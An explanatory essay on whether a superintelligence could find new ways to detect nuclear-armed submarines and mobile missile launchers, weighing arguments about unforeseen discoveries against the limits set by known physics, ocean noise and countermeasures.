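# Could a superintelligence find new ways to detect hidden nuclear forces?

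## Hidden nuclear forces and the kinds of discovery that could expose them

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if the state would still have usable weapons after an enemy struck first, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Several states protect this capability by hiding part of their arsenal on submarines that stay underwater for months or on heavy vehicles that move missiles from place to place.

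Some writers on artificial intelligence think that a superintelligence could end this concealment. A superintelligence is an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, lists among the possible results a "transparent ocean", in which navies could reliably find and follow submerged submarines. It also lists the pinpointing of mobile missile launchers and "unknown unknowns", weapons that nobody can yet describe. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure. They accept that AI may improve sensors dramatically, but point out that physics limits how much usable information, such as engine noise, gets through seawater.

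### Which forces hide, and why

A nuclear attack is suicidal if the victim keeps enough weapons to devastate the attacker in return. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways an attacker could avoid such retaliation in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI and other large risks. The attacker could destroy all of the victim's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles launched in return. Only a splendid first strike requires finding hidden weapons, so the argument about new means of detection concerns that route.

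Some nuclear weapons are not hidden. A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground with a missile inside. It takes months to dig in view of satellites and never moves, so an enemy knows where to aim. Its owner relies instead on thick walls, large numbers and the option of firing before the enemy's warheads land. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note that one missile with several separately aimed warheads can threaten as many as ten silos. A government that fears losing its silos this way has a reason to launch early in a crisis.

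A nuclear-powered submarine armed with nuclear ballistic missiles (SSBN) eases that pressure. Its reactor needs no air, so it can stay submerged. An enemy who cannot find it cannot aim at it, so its government can wait. This holds only at sea, since a submarine in port is at least as exposed as a silo.

Countries also hide nuclear missiles on land with mobile launchers, large vehicles that carry, raise and fire a ballistic missile (also called transporter-erector-launchers, or TELs). The launchers shelter under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and drive between hiding places at night or under cloud. The United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, the public would not have accepted nuclear missiles on its roads.

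States mix these forces very differently. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The split between Russia's road-mobile and silo-based missiles comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

| State | SSBNs | Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | Silo launchers | Aircraft with a nuclear role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | none | 400 | 65 bombers |
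| Russia | 13 | 198 | 126 | 60 bombers |
| China | 6 | 132 | about 340 | 20 bombers |
| France | 4 | none | none | 50 fighters |
| United Kingdom | 4 | none | none | none |

These totals overstate how much is hidden on a given day. The United States has eight to 10 of its 14 missile submarines on patrol at any time, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. Britain, whose nuclear force is entirely submarine-based, normally has one boat on patrol, with about 40 warheads aboard. China may also have fewer missiles in silos than its silo count suggests, because the US Defense Department has said only that more than 100 of the silos in three new fields hold missiles. China has another 300 launchers for the shorter-range DF-26 missile, and Kristensen and Korda assign a third of them a nuclear role.

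The other four nuclear states rely mostly on land-based missiles and aircraft. India has launched four SSBNs and may have begun putting about a dozen warheads on one of them for occasional patrols. Pakistan is still developing a sea-based missile, and North Korea has tested submarine-launched missiles but, as far as outsiders can tell, has not made them operational. Both countries carry their land-based missiles mainly on vehicles. Israel, which does not acknowledge its arsenal, may have nuclear cruise missiles on diesel-electric submarines.

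### Signals, noise and false alarms

To find any of these forces, a searcher has to detect a physical effect they cause. A signature is any such effect that a sensor could in principle register, such as sound, magnetism, heat or a wake. The signal is the part of the signature that reaches the sensor, mixed with background disturbance. Under water, this background comes from ships, waves, rain and animals. The noise floor is the level below which a signal is lost in the background. A more sensitive microphone does not help below that level, because it also picks up the background more accurately.

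More data sometimes helps where a better sensor does not. If the background varies at random while the signal holds steady, averaging *n* independent readings reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*, so a hundred readings reduce it tenfold. Collecting that many readings takes either time, during which the submarine keeps moving, or a great many sensors. *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology*, published on The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, describes the advantage as shifting between hiders and searchers over the decades but concludes that hiding a submarine has on the whole been easier than finding one.

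Lowering the threshold for counting a reading as a contact catches fainter submarines but also produces more false alarms. The size of the ocean makes this trade-off severe. Winter-Levy puts the search area at tens of millions of square miles. An area of 20 million square miles contains 200,000 squares measuring ten miles on a side. Even an excellent detector that erred in only one of every thousand empty squares would produce about 200 false alarms per sweep. If ten submarines were at sea and the detector found them all, roughly one contact in twenty would be real.

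Finding a real contact is also only the first step toward striking it. Detection means noticing that something is there, tracking means following it continuously, and targeting means knowing its location precisely enough and soon enough to strike it. These differ largely in how current the information must be. An hour after its last known position, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within a circle of about 310 square kilometres. After three hours the circle is nine times as large. A method that detected submarines reliably but reported them half a day late would be a major scientific advance, but would not by itself threaten any country's second strike.

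### Why the attacker needs every boat at once

Finding most of a hidden force is not enough, because one surviving submarine could destroy most of the attacker's large cities. An American SSBN has 20 missiles, and Kristensen and Korda estimate an average of four or five warheads on each, so one boat carries about 80 to 100. Winter-Levy gives 200 as the upper limit. The attacker also cannot sink the submarines one by one over several weeks, because the first loss would alert the remaining crews and their government.

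A small calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose ten SSBNs are at sea and the attacker finds each with a probability of 95%. If the ten searches are independent of one another, the chance of finding all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, at least one will survive about 40% of the time. To have a 95% chance of destroying all ten, the attacker would need about a 99.5% chance against each. The odds are worse if detection, tracking and targeting must all succeed. If each step works 95% of the time, the chance per submarine falls to 86% and the chance of destroying all ten falls to about 21%. Russia also has 198 mobile launchers on land. If all of them had left their bases, a 99% chance against each would give the attacker about a 14% chance of destroying them all.

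The independence assumption is questionable, though. Submarines of one class share a design, so they would probably share a newly discovered signature, and the misses might then be correlated. In the extreme case, the method exposes either the entire fleet or none of it, and the chance of finding all ten boats is the full 95%. The attacker would then need to know beforehand whether the method works, which is hard to establish without a rehearsal against the real fleet. The calculation is also much less reassuring for a state with one boat on patrol, because the chance of finding that boat is 95% even if the assumption holds.

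### Four kinds of discovery

A superintelligence could be much better than humans at science and still be unable to do some things. Goldstein and Salib think that the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate how much it could change, and that the second most common is to assume "arbitrarily powerful" systems that can overcome any difficulty. Asking exactly what the superintelligence is supposed to discover helps avoid both mistakes. There are four possibilities, and known physics leaves much more room for some than for others.

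One kind of discovery is a new law of fundamental physics. Radioactivity is the clearest historical example. In 1896, Henri Becquerel found that uranium salts could darken a wrapped photographic plate. No existing theory gave any reason to expect this, and physicists later had to add new forces of nature to explain radioactivity. The equivalent today would be an unknown particle that submarine reactors emit and that some detector could pick up from far away.

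A new effect is an unnoticed consequence of known physical laws. The noise of the first nuclear submarines is an example. These submarines hardly ever surfaced, so radar was nearly useless against them and they seemed almost impossible to find. Then, during early exercises, the US Navy realised that their reactors and steam machinery made a continuous noise, which it could pick up at long range with the passive sonar (underwater listening equipment) it had developed to look for diesel submarines. *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, calls this an "unexpected vulnerability". The engineers involved all knew that pumps and turbines make noise, but they had missed how much it would matter in the ocean.

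A new instrument is a better device for detecting a known signature. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and navies have long flown detectors to look for this disturbance. A quantum magnetometer, which measures the field through its influence on individual atoms, could register smaller disturbances than older devices can. The noise floor, here the natural variation of the magnetic field, would still limit what it could detect.

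New inference means drawing more information from data already collected. For example, a navy might run a learning algorithm over its archive of sonar recordings and recognise submarines that human operators mistook for background noise.

The distinction matters partly because the hiding side can prepare for some discoveries better than others. Submarine designers already work to reduce noise and magnetism, so a new instrument or inference relies on a signature they are watching. A new physical effect or law could expose something no designer has thought to suppress.

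*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), by the political scientist Eli Sanchez, is the most recent survey of candidate technologies and covers quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. It finds that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, that the gain is "evolutionary rather than revolutionary", and that a threat to SSBNs in the coming decades is highly unlikely. This is strong evidence about instruments and inferences that people can already name, but much weaker evidence about an effect that nobody has noticed, because a survey can only cover existing proposals.

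### Two questions

Whether a superintelligence could find a new way to detect submarines depends first on whether they produce a signature that stands out from background noise at a useful distance and that navies have missed or failed to exploit. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, examines a similar question for the 2050s, when the next generation of nuclear-armed submarines will be in service. A superintelligence makes the question harder to answer because it might do decades of research in much less time, but it would not change what a submarine gives off.

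Even if such a signature exists, it is a separate question whether one state could find it, prove that it works and use it against an entire hidden force before the other side responded. From the 1960s to the 1980s, according to Winter-Levy, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Navy exploited that noise for years, yet in Winter-Levy's judgement a splendid first strike never became possible.

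## The case that a superintelligence would find something unanticipated

Proponents of the unknown-unknowns argument claim that a superintelligence could find hidden forces by a method no one can now name. People who think submarines are safe usually argue that nobody can name a method that would find them. Proponents reply that listing the weaknesses of today's sensors does not address their main worry.

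*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sorts possible AI-made weapons by their effect on nuclear deterrence. Some would give a state "subnuclear dominance", meaning it could overpower its rivals but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. Others would remove that fear and give the state a "strategic monopoly". A transparent ocean belongs to the second group, and the "unknown unknowns" could too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect such surprises because a superintelligence would speed up all military research at once. They also recall that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard read the remark and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction.

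The Rutherford story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what known physics allows, but not how often this happens, because people rarely retell the cases in which the expert was right.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further, arguing that the military advantage from superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Both this claim and the phrase "unknown unknowns" leave open whether the discovery would be a new law, effect, instrument or inference. That makes the claim hard to refute, and also hard to assign a probability. The Strategist describes an earlier form of this worry, the "transparent oceans anxiety" in Western writing of the 1970s and 1980s, as a "partially unfalsifiable disquiet". Newer writers add superintelligence as a reason why the long-awaited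 breakthrough might now arrive.

### Fast science and slow submarines

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, gives the most detailed version of that reason. It starts from the way governments plan. A navy that orders a submarine has to guess what science will be able to do over the boat's whole life. Work on the first Columbia-class boat, the next American SSBN, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the Navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Such plans make sense only if science moves at a roughly predictable pace. Generous and colleagues describe defence programmes and science as running on separate clocks, and argue that AI will put them out of step.

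Extrapolating from the trends of 2010 or 2015 would have underestimated several later advances made with AI. In a recurring contest to predict the shapes of proteins, accuracy on the hardest cases rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that rate, it would have matched laboratory measurement in the 2070s, but the AI system AlphaFold did so within a few years. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations, a gain that would have taken computer hardware about 23 years if its speed doubled every 18 months. Another AI system predicted nearly 400,000 new stable materials, when researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year.

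All three are examples of new inference. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that experimenters had already measured, and the other two systems worked from existing records or calculations. They show that AI can make decades of progress in much less time where the data exist, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast anyone could find a physical effect that no instrument has recorded.

Generous and colleagues describe a second mechanism that does bear on new effects. They cite Jamshid Sourati and James Evans, who found that an important new material is discovered more than 50% later on average, and in some cases more than a decade later, when the researchers who hold the separate ideas behind it are several acquaintances apart. An AI system that has read every field does not have to wait for those researchers to meet. Submarine detection looks like a good candidate for this sort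 of delay, because a submarine disturbs the sea in ways that belong to acoustics, chemistry, marine biology and nuclear physics, and few people know all of these well. If a marine biologist has already published an observation that would interest a sonar engineer, a system that reads both literatures might notice the connection.

The speed of progress matters because nuclear states have so far had time to adjust their deterrents. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines that the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. The United States would then have been strongly tempted to strike first. In reality, the missile's component technologies arrived slowly enough for both sides to spread their forces. *Superintelligence and the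 Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if AI keeps scaling. At that pace, an SSBN designed for 40 years of ordinary progress would face several centuries' worth.

### Thousands of cheap attempts

The next step in the Los Alamos argument is about cost. Six specialists paid $20,000 a month each to look for a new way to break a code would cost about $1.4 million a year and, if they were very efficient, might produce one promising idea in that time. According to Generous and colleagues, AI agents can generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a few hundred dollars, or less than a dollar each. At that price, an attempt is worth making even if its chance of success is a millionth of the human team's.

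The arithmetic is powerful. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each independent attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, ten thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and thirty thousand give 95%. Generous and colleagues think it reasonable to guess that rival states are, or soon will be, generating and evaluating tens of thousands of candidate breakthroughs in military technology every week.

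But if no usable signature exists, *p* is zero and no number of attempts helps. The attempts may not be independent, since agents with the same training and the same reading could all miss the same thing. Someone also has to recognise a success. Generous and colleagues restrict the argument to problems where checking a solution takes few resources, naming three: the design of shaped charges (explosives that focus their blast), the mathematics of code-breaking, and new methods for identifying undersea vehicles.

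Code-breaking fits the description fully, since anyone can quickly check the proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them together. Submarine detection fits it only in part, because the available checks vary widely in cost and in what they can establish.

The easiest way to check a proposed signal is to calculate whether it would rise above the noise floor at a useful distance. This should eliminate most bad ideas. However, the calculation relies on a model of the ocean, which is likely to omit an effect that nobody has noticed.

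A navy can also test an idea on recordings it already holds. This takes little work when it knows where the submarines were, as it does for its own. Its knowledge of foreign submarines is patchier and comes mainly from occasions when older methods worked, so noisier submarines and easier conditions are probably over-represented.

Trials at sea come next, and they need ships or aircraft, a cooperating submarine and a range of depths, seasons and weather. Even if a preliminary filter wrongly passed only one bad idea in a thousand, a search through 100,000 ideas would leave about 100 false leads to test at sea, along with any real one.

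The detector must also be shown to give very few false alarms. To give no more than two per sweep of the 200,000 ten-mile squares in the earlier example, it could err in at most one empty square in 100,000. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without an error, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the detector meets this standard would therefore take about 300,000 readings without a false alarm, or one and a half sweeps of the area. A satellite might manage that fairly quickly, but a ship would not.

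The Los Alamos argument relies on ideas being easy to check, so it is strongest for the least surprising discoveries on the list. A new inference from well-labelled recordings is easy to check. A new instrument is harder to check, because someone has to build it and take it to sea. A new effect or law is the hardest, because the evidence that would confirm it does not exist until someone collects it.

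Generous and colleagues conclude that no theory predicts what breakthroughs 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer could make, and that the only way to know is to try. This is a good reason to run the search, and they want the American national laboratories to build a computing centre for it, but it is not a forecast that the search would succeed. Their argument also rests on ignorance about the agents rather than about submarines.

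### Known sensors at a lower price

One can also be alarmed about hidden forces without assuming an unanticipated discovery. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the obstacle to finding them has been cost rather than physical impossibility. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. For submarines, the relevant hardware would be satellites whose radar can detect a boat's surface wake in certain conditions, satellites that use lasers to probe roughly the top 200 metres of the sea, and underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites find.

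In a longer assessment, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale writes that there are no "silver-bullet technologies" for finding hidden nuclear forces, so a searcher would have to combine several methods. Most of the improvement would come from software, such as better signal processing and merging data from different sensors. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could deploy such a system in two to four years, and does not assume superintelligence. The one exotic possibility in the assessment is a compact detector for the neutrinos that reactors emit, which Pimpale calls a "wildcard" that may not be physically feasible.

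Finding mobile launchers would require even fewer new discoveries. Pimpale thinks they are easier targets for sensors because they are truck-sized objects on land. He also thinks a country could build satellites that follow trucks continuously, even without an AI advantage.

This case therefore rests on new instruments and new inferences, produced in large numbers. A new effect would matter only for the neutrino wildcard. That makes Pimpale's case easier to examine than the unknown-unknowns argument, but Pimpale also lists hard physical limits that weaken it: a submarine's magnetic signal fades with the cube of distance, cloud and sea ice block laser light, and the ocean's own noise masks faint sounds. Lower prices help with only some of these limits. Averaging over ten times as many listening devices cuts the random noise about threefold at best, and ten laser satellites above the same cloud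 detect no more than one would.

Pimpale has two further doubts. One is that AI would struggle to speed up mass production, because factories rely on practical knowledge that nobody has written down. The other is that research can go only as fast as people can carry out experiments, a limit Pimpale expects to remain even if the AI were infinitely capable. This second doubt is a bigger problem for the unknown-unknowns argument than for Pimpale's own, because radar satellites already exist, while an undiscovered effect would need experiments from the beginning.

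### The Australian forecast

Bradbury and colleagues come closest to quantifying unknown discoveries. Their 2020 study for the Australian National University starts from the premise that nobody can project science in detail more than about a decade ahead, and gives lasers and the gene-editing tool CRISPR as examples of surprises. The team therefore judged broad areas of research instead of particular devices. The study does not mention superintelligence.

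At a workshop in May 2019, the team chose ten developments that would affect whether the oceans become transparent, including better batteries, underwater communication, ocean modelling, sensors "based on new science", and improvements in hiding. They linked these with conditional judgements of the form "if this happens, that is likely", where "likely" usually meant 75% and "very likely" meant 90%. Then they drew opinions from 16 papers and reports, weighted each for reliability, and used a program called Intelfuze to combine everything.

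The program uses subjective logic, a form of probability that keeps track of missing evidence. An opinion has three parts that add up to one: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. It also has a base rate *a*, the probability one would give with no evidence at all. The resulting probability is

*P* = *b* + *a* × *u*.

With no evidence, *u* is one and *P* equals the base rate. The team started every question at 50% because each had two possible answers, then ran the model four times.

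| What the model assumed | Probability that the oceans become transparent by the 2050s | Certainty of that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All ten developments counted | 80% | 79% |
| Searcher gains no advantage from geography | 71% | 70% |
| No progress in hiding | 88% | 77% |
| Neither geographical advantage nor progress in hiding | 83% | 65% |

Progress in hiding lowers the probability only from 88% to 80%, which is why the study's subtitle describes avoiding detection as a task that "may be insuperable". Bradbury has since written that the submarine era will probably end in the 2050s.

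The figures deserve less weight than their precision suggests. To judge whether new sensors would detect the next generation of quiet submarines, the team used six sources: one on identifying sharks from DNA in seawater, one on traces of hydrocarbons, two on neutrinos from nuclear reactors, and two general reports on undersea warfare. The team concluded from the shark paper that success was "very likely". It used one of the general reports, published by a Washington think tank in 2015, as evidence on eight of the ten developments, so a single writer's optimism could raise many of the numbers at once. The 50% starting point reflects the number of possible answers alone.

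The study also counts an ocean as transparent once sensors can detect submarines, whether or not anyone could track or target them.

The team acknowledged much of this. In *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*, Williams (2020) calls the model "inherently subjective" and expects its structure, probabilities and evidence to change. Other specialists disagreed with the forecast. The naval scholar Norman Friedman, writing for the same university project in 2019, judged that SSBNs were likely to become less vulnerable, and Sanchez found no serious threat to them in the coming decades. The 80% is best read as a careful record of what one varied group of scientists believed in 2019. Their forecast depends on combining new instruments with new inference methods, and its "new science" heading leaves room for a new effect.

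### Great power, low credence

In the LessWrong post, the writer supposes that automated research could put the United States years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals, and accepts that satellites mapping wakes, or oceans full of autonomous sensors, might locate submarines. The writer still gives "low credence" to the idea that finding and destroying weapons would be enough by itself to defeat deterrence.

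The doubt is whether an attacker could be certain of finding every hidden weapon at once. The defender can cheaply add camouflage and decoys, and the attacker would have to tell every decoy from a real weapon. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, similarly argues that countermeasures could thwart such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

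This objection would apply to any of the four kinds of discovery, whether a new law of physics or a better sonar algorithm, provided that the defender learns of the method in time. It also exposes a gap in the unknown-unknowns argument. If that argument counts detection methods that nobody can name, it should also count countermeasures that nobody can name, and a defender with a comparable AI could look for those.

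For that reason, the LessWrong writer thinks the United States probably could not undermine China's deterrent even with a lead in AI, because China has its own AI industry and would use the time its weapons gave it to improve them. The writer is less confident about Russia, which has almost no capacity to compete in AI, and expects the smaller nuclear powers to be even more vulnerable.

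## The case that the relevant physics is mature and constraining

The mature-physics argument holds that physicists understand the laws behind every signature a submarine could have well enough to rule out most ways of finding one. Someone who accepts this argument can also accept that AI will do a century of science in ten years, and still doubt that much of that science will help find submarines.

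### Why a new law of physics would not help

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday phenomena, including biology, chemistry and technology. Carroll calls these laws the Core Theory. It combines Einstein's theory of gravity with the Standard Model, which describes the known particles and the electromagnetic, strong and weak forces. Ordinary matter involves only a small part of this theory. Atoms consist of electrons and two kinds of quark, and electromagnetism and gravity account for nearly everything atoms do outside their nuclei.

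Physics is unfinished. Nobody knows what dark matter is made of or what happens at the centre of a black hole. But Carroll's claim covers a limited domain, and it depends on the Core Theory being an effective field theory, which describes only events below some energy. Such a theory specifies where it applies. Once experiments have confirmed it across a range of energies and interaction strengths, physicists can expect it to hold throughout that range.

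Undiscovered heavy particles could still have small effects inside the domain. In the simplest case, a particle of mass *M* alters a process at energy *E* by a fraction of about

(*E*/*M*)²,

if it interacts about as strongly as familiar particles do. Physicists measure both quantities in electronvolts. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts per atom, and the particles that leave a decaying nucleus in a reactor carry up to about ten million (10⁷) each. Colliders have searched well beyond 10¹¹. A new particle at 10¹¹ would therefore change what happens in a reactor by about one part in a hundred million, and would change chemistry by far less.

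The weak force shows how severe this suppression is. Its carrier particles have masses of nearly 10¹¹ electronvolts, so neutrinos, which respond only to this force and gravity, mostly pass straight through the Earth. A force with a heavier carrier would normally be even harder to detect.

That leaves new particles that are light, for which Carroll relies on two sets of experiments. Any particle that interacts with electrons or quarks can also emerge when they collide, at a rate that depends on the strength of the same interaction, so colliders would already have produced it unless the interaction is very weak. A light particle could also carry a new force over long distances, but physicists using torsion balances, which measure the twist of a suspended weight, have excluded any such force that matches gravity in strength at ranges above about a tenth of a millimetre. Even a force that strong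 would be of little use, because at a distance of one kilometre a 20,000-tonne submarine pulls on an object with about a ten-billionth of the force of the Earth's gravity.

A weak interaction also reduces detections twice, because a new particle would have to come out of the submarine and then register in the sensor. If *g* measures how strongly the particle interacts with ordinary matter, each step happens at a rate proportional to *g*², so the number of detections is proportional to *g*⁴. A particle that interacts ten times more weakly gives 10,000 times fewer detections. Neutrinos avoid the first reduction, because the fragments of a split uranium nucleus have to emit them to become stable, but a sensor still registers almost none of them.

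When Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, an ordinary photographic plate was sensitive enough and nobody had looked before. Physicists have since examined ordinary matter and reactors with far more sensitive instruments. Carroll points out that the last fundamental discovery anyone put to technological use was the pion, a short-lived particle found in 1947. A superintelligence might well explain dark matter or unite gravity with quantum theory, but the new physics would almost certainly involve energies too high or interactions too weak to help a sensor detect a submarine.

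Carroll lists some loopholes. His reasoning assumes quantum field theory, so if that framework failed somewhere in ordinary matter, the guarantee would fail there too. No experiment has found such a failure. Known physics comes closer to excluding a new law than to excluding any of the other three kinds of discovery.

### What can leave a submarine

Without a new force, a submarine can affect a distant sensor only in known ways. The strong and weak forces act only across distances smaller than an atom, so only electromagnetism and gravity reach further. The submarine can also emit particles, shed matter and heat, or push the water, which creates sound and waves that travel outward.

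| Carrier | What the submarine contributes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and water motion | Machinery noise, flow past the hull, a wake | Background noise, and waves and currents that blur the wake |
| Electromagnetic fields | A magnetised hull, weak electric currents, reflected light | Seawater absorbs light and radio waves, and steady fields fade steeply with distance |
| Gravity | The mass of the boat | The boat weighs as much as the water it displaces, so most of the effect cancels |
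| Particles | Neutrinos, neutrons and gamma rays from the reactor | Water stops neutrons and gamma rays within metres, and neutrinos pass through sensors too |
| Released matter and heat | Warm cooling water, traces of metal and paint | The sea dilutes them and currents carry them off |

Engineers can always invent new sensors, but each one will have to respond to a carrier in the left-hand column, so a list of carriers is much more useful than a list of sensors to anyone worried about surprises.

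To put a limit on a carrier, one needs to know how strong the signal is at the submarine, how fast it fades and how much background it has to exceed. Suppose a signal of strength *S* fades with the *n*th power of distance and has to exceed a noise level *N*. The greatest range at which a sensor can pick it up is then proportional to

(*S*/*N*)^(1/*n*).

A submarine's magnetic field fades with the cube of distance, so a magnetometer with a thousand times less noise would have ten times the range. The gain would be smaller if some of the noise came from the sea and the Earth rather than the magnetometer.

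As Winter-Levy explained to 80,000 Hours, seawater is almost opaque to electromagnetic radiation, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it, though the ocean distorts it. Navies therefore rely on sound to find submarines, but modern submarines make so little low-frequency sound that two of them sometimes collide.

After a detection, a seabed sensor has to send its report through the same water that hides the submarine. Bruce Jones and David Victor argue in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) that underwater physics sharply limits "kill webs", networks of connected devices that find and attack targets together. Jones told Newsweek, for O'Connor's *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (2026), that "basic problems of physics" restrict how far, how fast and how much an operator can communicate with an underwater drone. The introduction to the Brookings report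 adds that physics keeps the seas far from transparent "for now". Since the laws of physics will not change, "for now" can only refer to what engineers manage to do within them.

This part of the argument applies much more strongly to submarines than to mobile launchers. Air lets light and radar through, so satellites can already detect a launcher in the open from hundreds of kilometres away.

### Sanchez's estimates

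Many forecasts of a transparent ocean focus on how sensitive future sensors will be. A 2025 article from City St George's describes satellites that detect ripples and temperature differences at the sea surface, and magnetometers that "until recently" were limited by physics and sensitivity. Sanchez, whose doctorate is in nuclear science and engineering, tested such predictions for *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*. An earlier talk on the same question, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, explains the method and the reasons for each verdict.

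Sanchez surveyed the sensing technologies that come up most often in the debate and estimated the relevant quantities for each to the nearest factor of ten. Estimates this crude are enough to rule out a method that falls short by a factor of 10,000, but they are too rough to decide the matter when the shortfall is only a factor of three.

Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors fail because they do not address what currently limits detection. Coy (2025), an MIT thesis on quantum magnetometers, compares the magnetic disturbance from a submarine with the magnetic noise of the environment, which sets the noise floor.

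Sensors in space and laser detection from above the water fail because they would need technological advances "far exceeding what appears plausible in the foreseeable future". This verdict is more vulnerable to a superintelligence, because what looks plausible depends on how fast people expect engineering to move, and the Los Alamos paper predicts that AI will change that pace. So Sanchez's case against quantum magnetometers should remain almost as strong if research accelerates greatly, but the case against space sensors and lasers needs a further argument that the missing advances are physically impossible, or nearly so.

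The one exception is AI applied to passive sonar, where Sanchez calls the likely gain evolutionary, based on algorithms' results in the unclassified literature. Those results are good evidence about current algorithms, but they do not show the limits of later ones, and navies do not publish their best results. Any limit on later algorithms has to come from acoustics, specifically from how much of the submarine's sound remains in the recording.

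The conclusion is also limited in scope. According to the Belfer Center's summary, Sanchez finds no meaningful near-term threat to SSBN forces that are survivable now. That is less reassuring for a state whose boats are noisy or must pass through waters that an enemy watches closely.

Bradbury and colleagues came to nearly the opposite view, and Williams, a member of the team, wrote that the advantages of SSBNs were "likely to evaporate". The Australian team judged whether whole fields of research would advance and whether the advances would probably help the searcher, while Sanchez asked how large an advance the searcher would need. For technologies that people can already name, Sanchez's question is much more relevant, so Sanchez's answer deserves more weight. Stefanick (2025) also thinks new technology is more likely to protect SSBNs than to expose them.

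### Where the sceptics stop

Sceptics differ in how they treat inventions that nobody has proposed. When asked for the best story about AI and submarines, Winter-Levy said that AI might either invent "totally new methods" or improve on what states already do by combining data from thousands of sensors. Winter-Levy set the first possibility aside and gave reasons to doubt the second: the ocean is noisy, underwater drones have little endurance, and the number of sensors would be enormous.

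The postponed question came up again when the interview turned to a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. Winter-Levy answered that powerful systems "won't be able to evade the laws of physics". He also mentioned an argument by Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, that some of the problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI, but was not sure about going that far. Lalwani thought a fast takeoff could "really change the calculus" on deterrence and wanted governments to take it seriously even if they thought it unlikely.

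Overall, they judge that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, mostly because of the difficulty of striking everything at once, countermeasures and the caution of political leaders. They rely less on physics, and their appeal to it is an incomplete answer to unforeseen methods. Such methods would also obey the laws of physics, so one has to show that those laws rule them out.

Goldstein and Salib warn against positing "godlike" AIs. If we assume a superintelligence is godlike, no fact about seawater could count against the claim that it would find the submarines, because we have already assumed that it can. Goldstein and Salib also point out that there is little an AI could attack by other means. The first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment, and today's weapons are not networked, so an AI could not simply hack them. Even so, Goldstein and Salib call for analyses far more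 sophisticated than their own.

### Known laws, unknown consequences

The main objection to the mature-physics argument is that people can know a law completely and still not know what follows from it. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found a copper-oxide ceramic that began to lose its electrical resistance at about 35 degrees above absolute zero. The previous record was about 23. Within a year other researchers had a related material that lost its resistance at about 93 degrees, a temperature that liquid nitrogen can reach. These materials obey an equation for electrons and nuclei that physicists had known since the 1920s, yet the discovery surprised them, and they were still arguing about the mechanism decades later.

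Physicists got so little warning from the equation because nobody could solve it for a real ceramic. Each electron has a spin that can point up or down, so a full description of *n* spins takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 spins that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a speck of ceramic contains vastly more than 300 electrons. Physicists therefore have to use approximations, which can miss effects they did not think to include.

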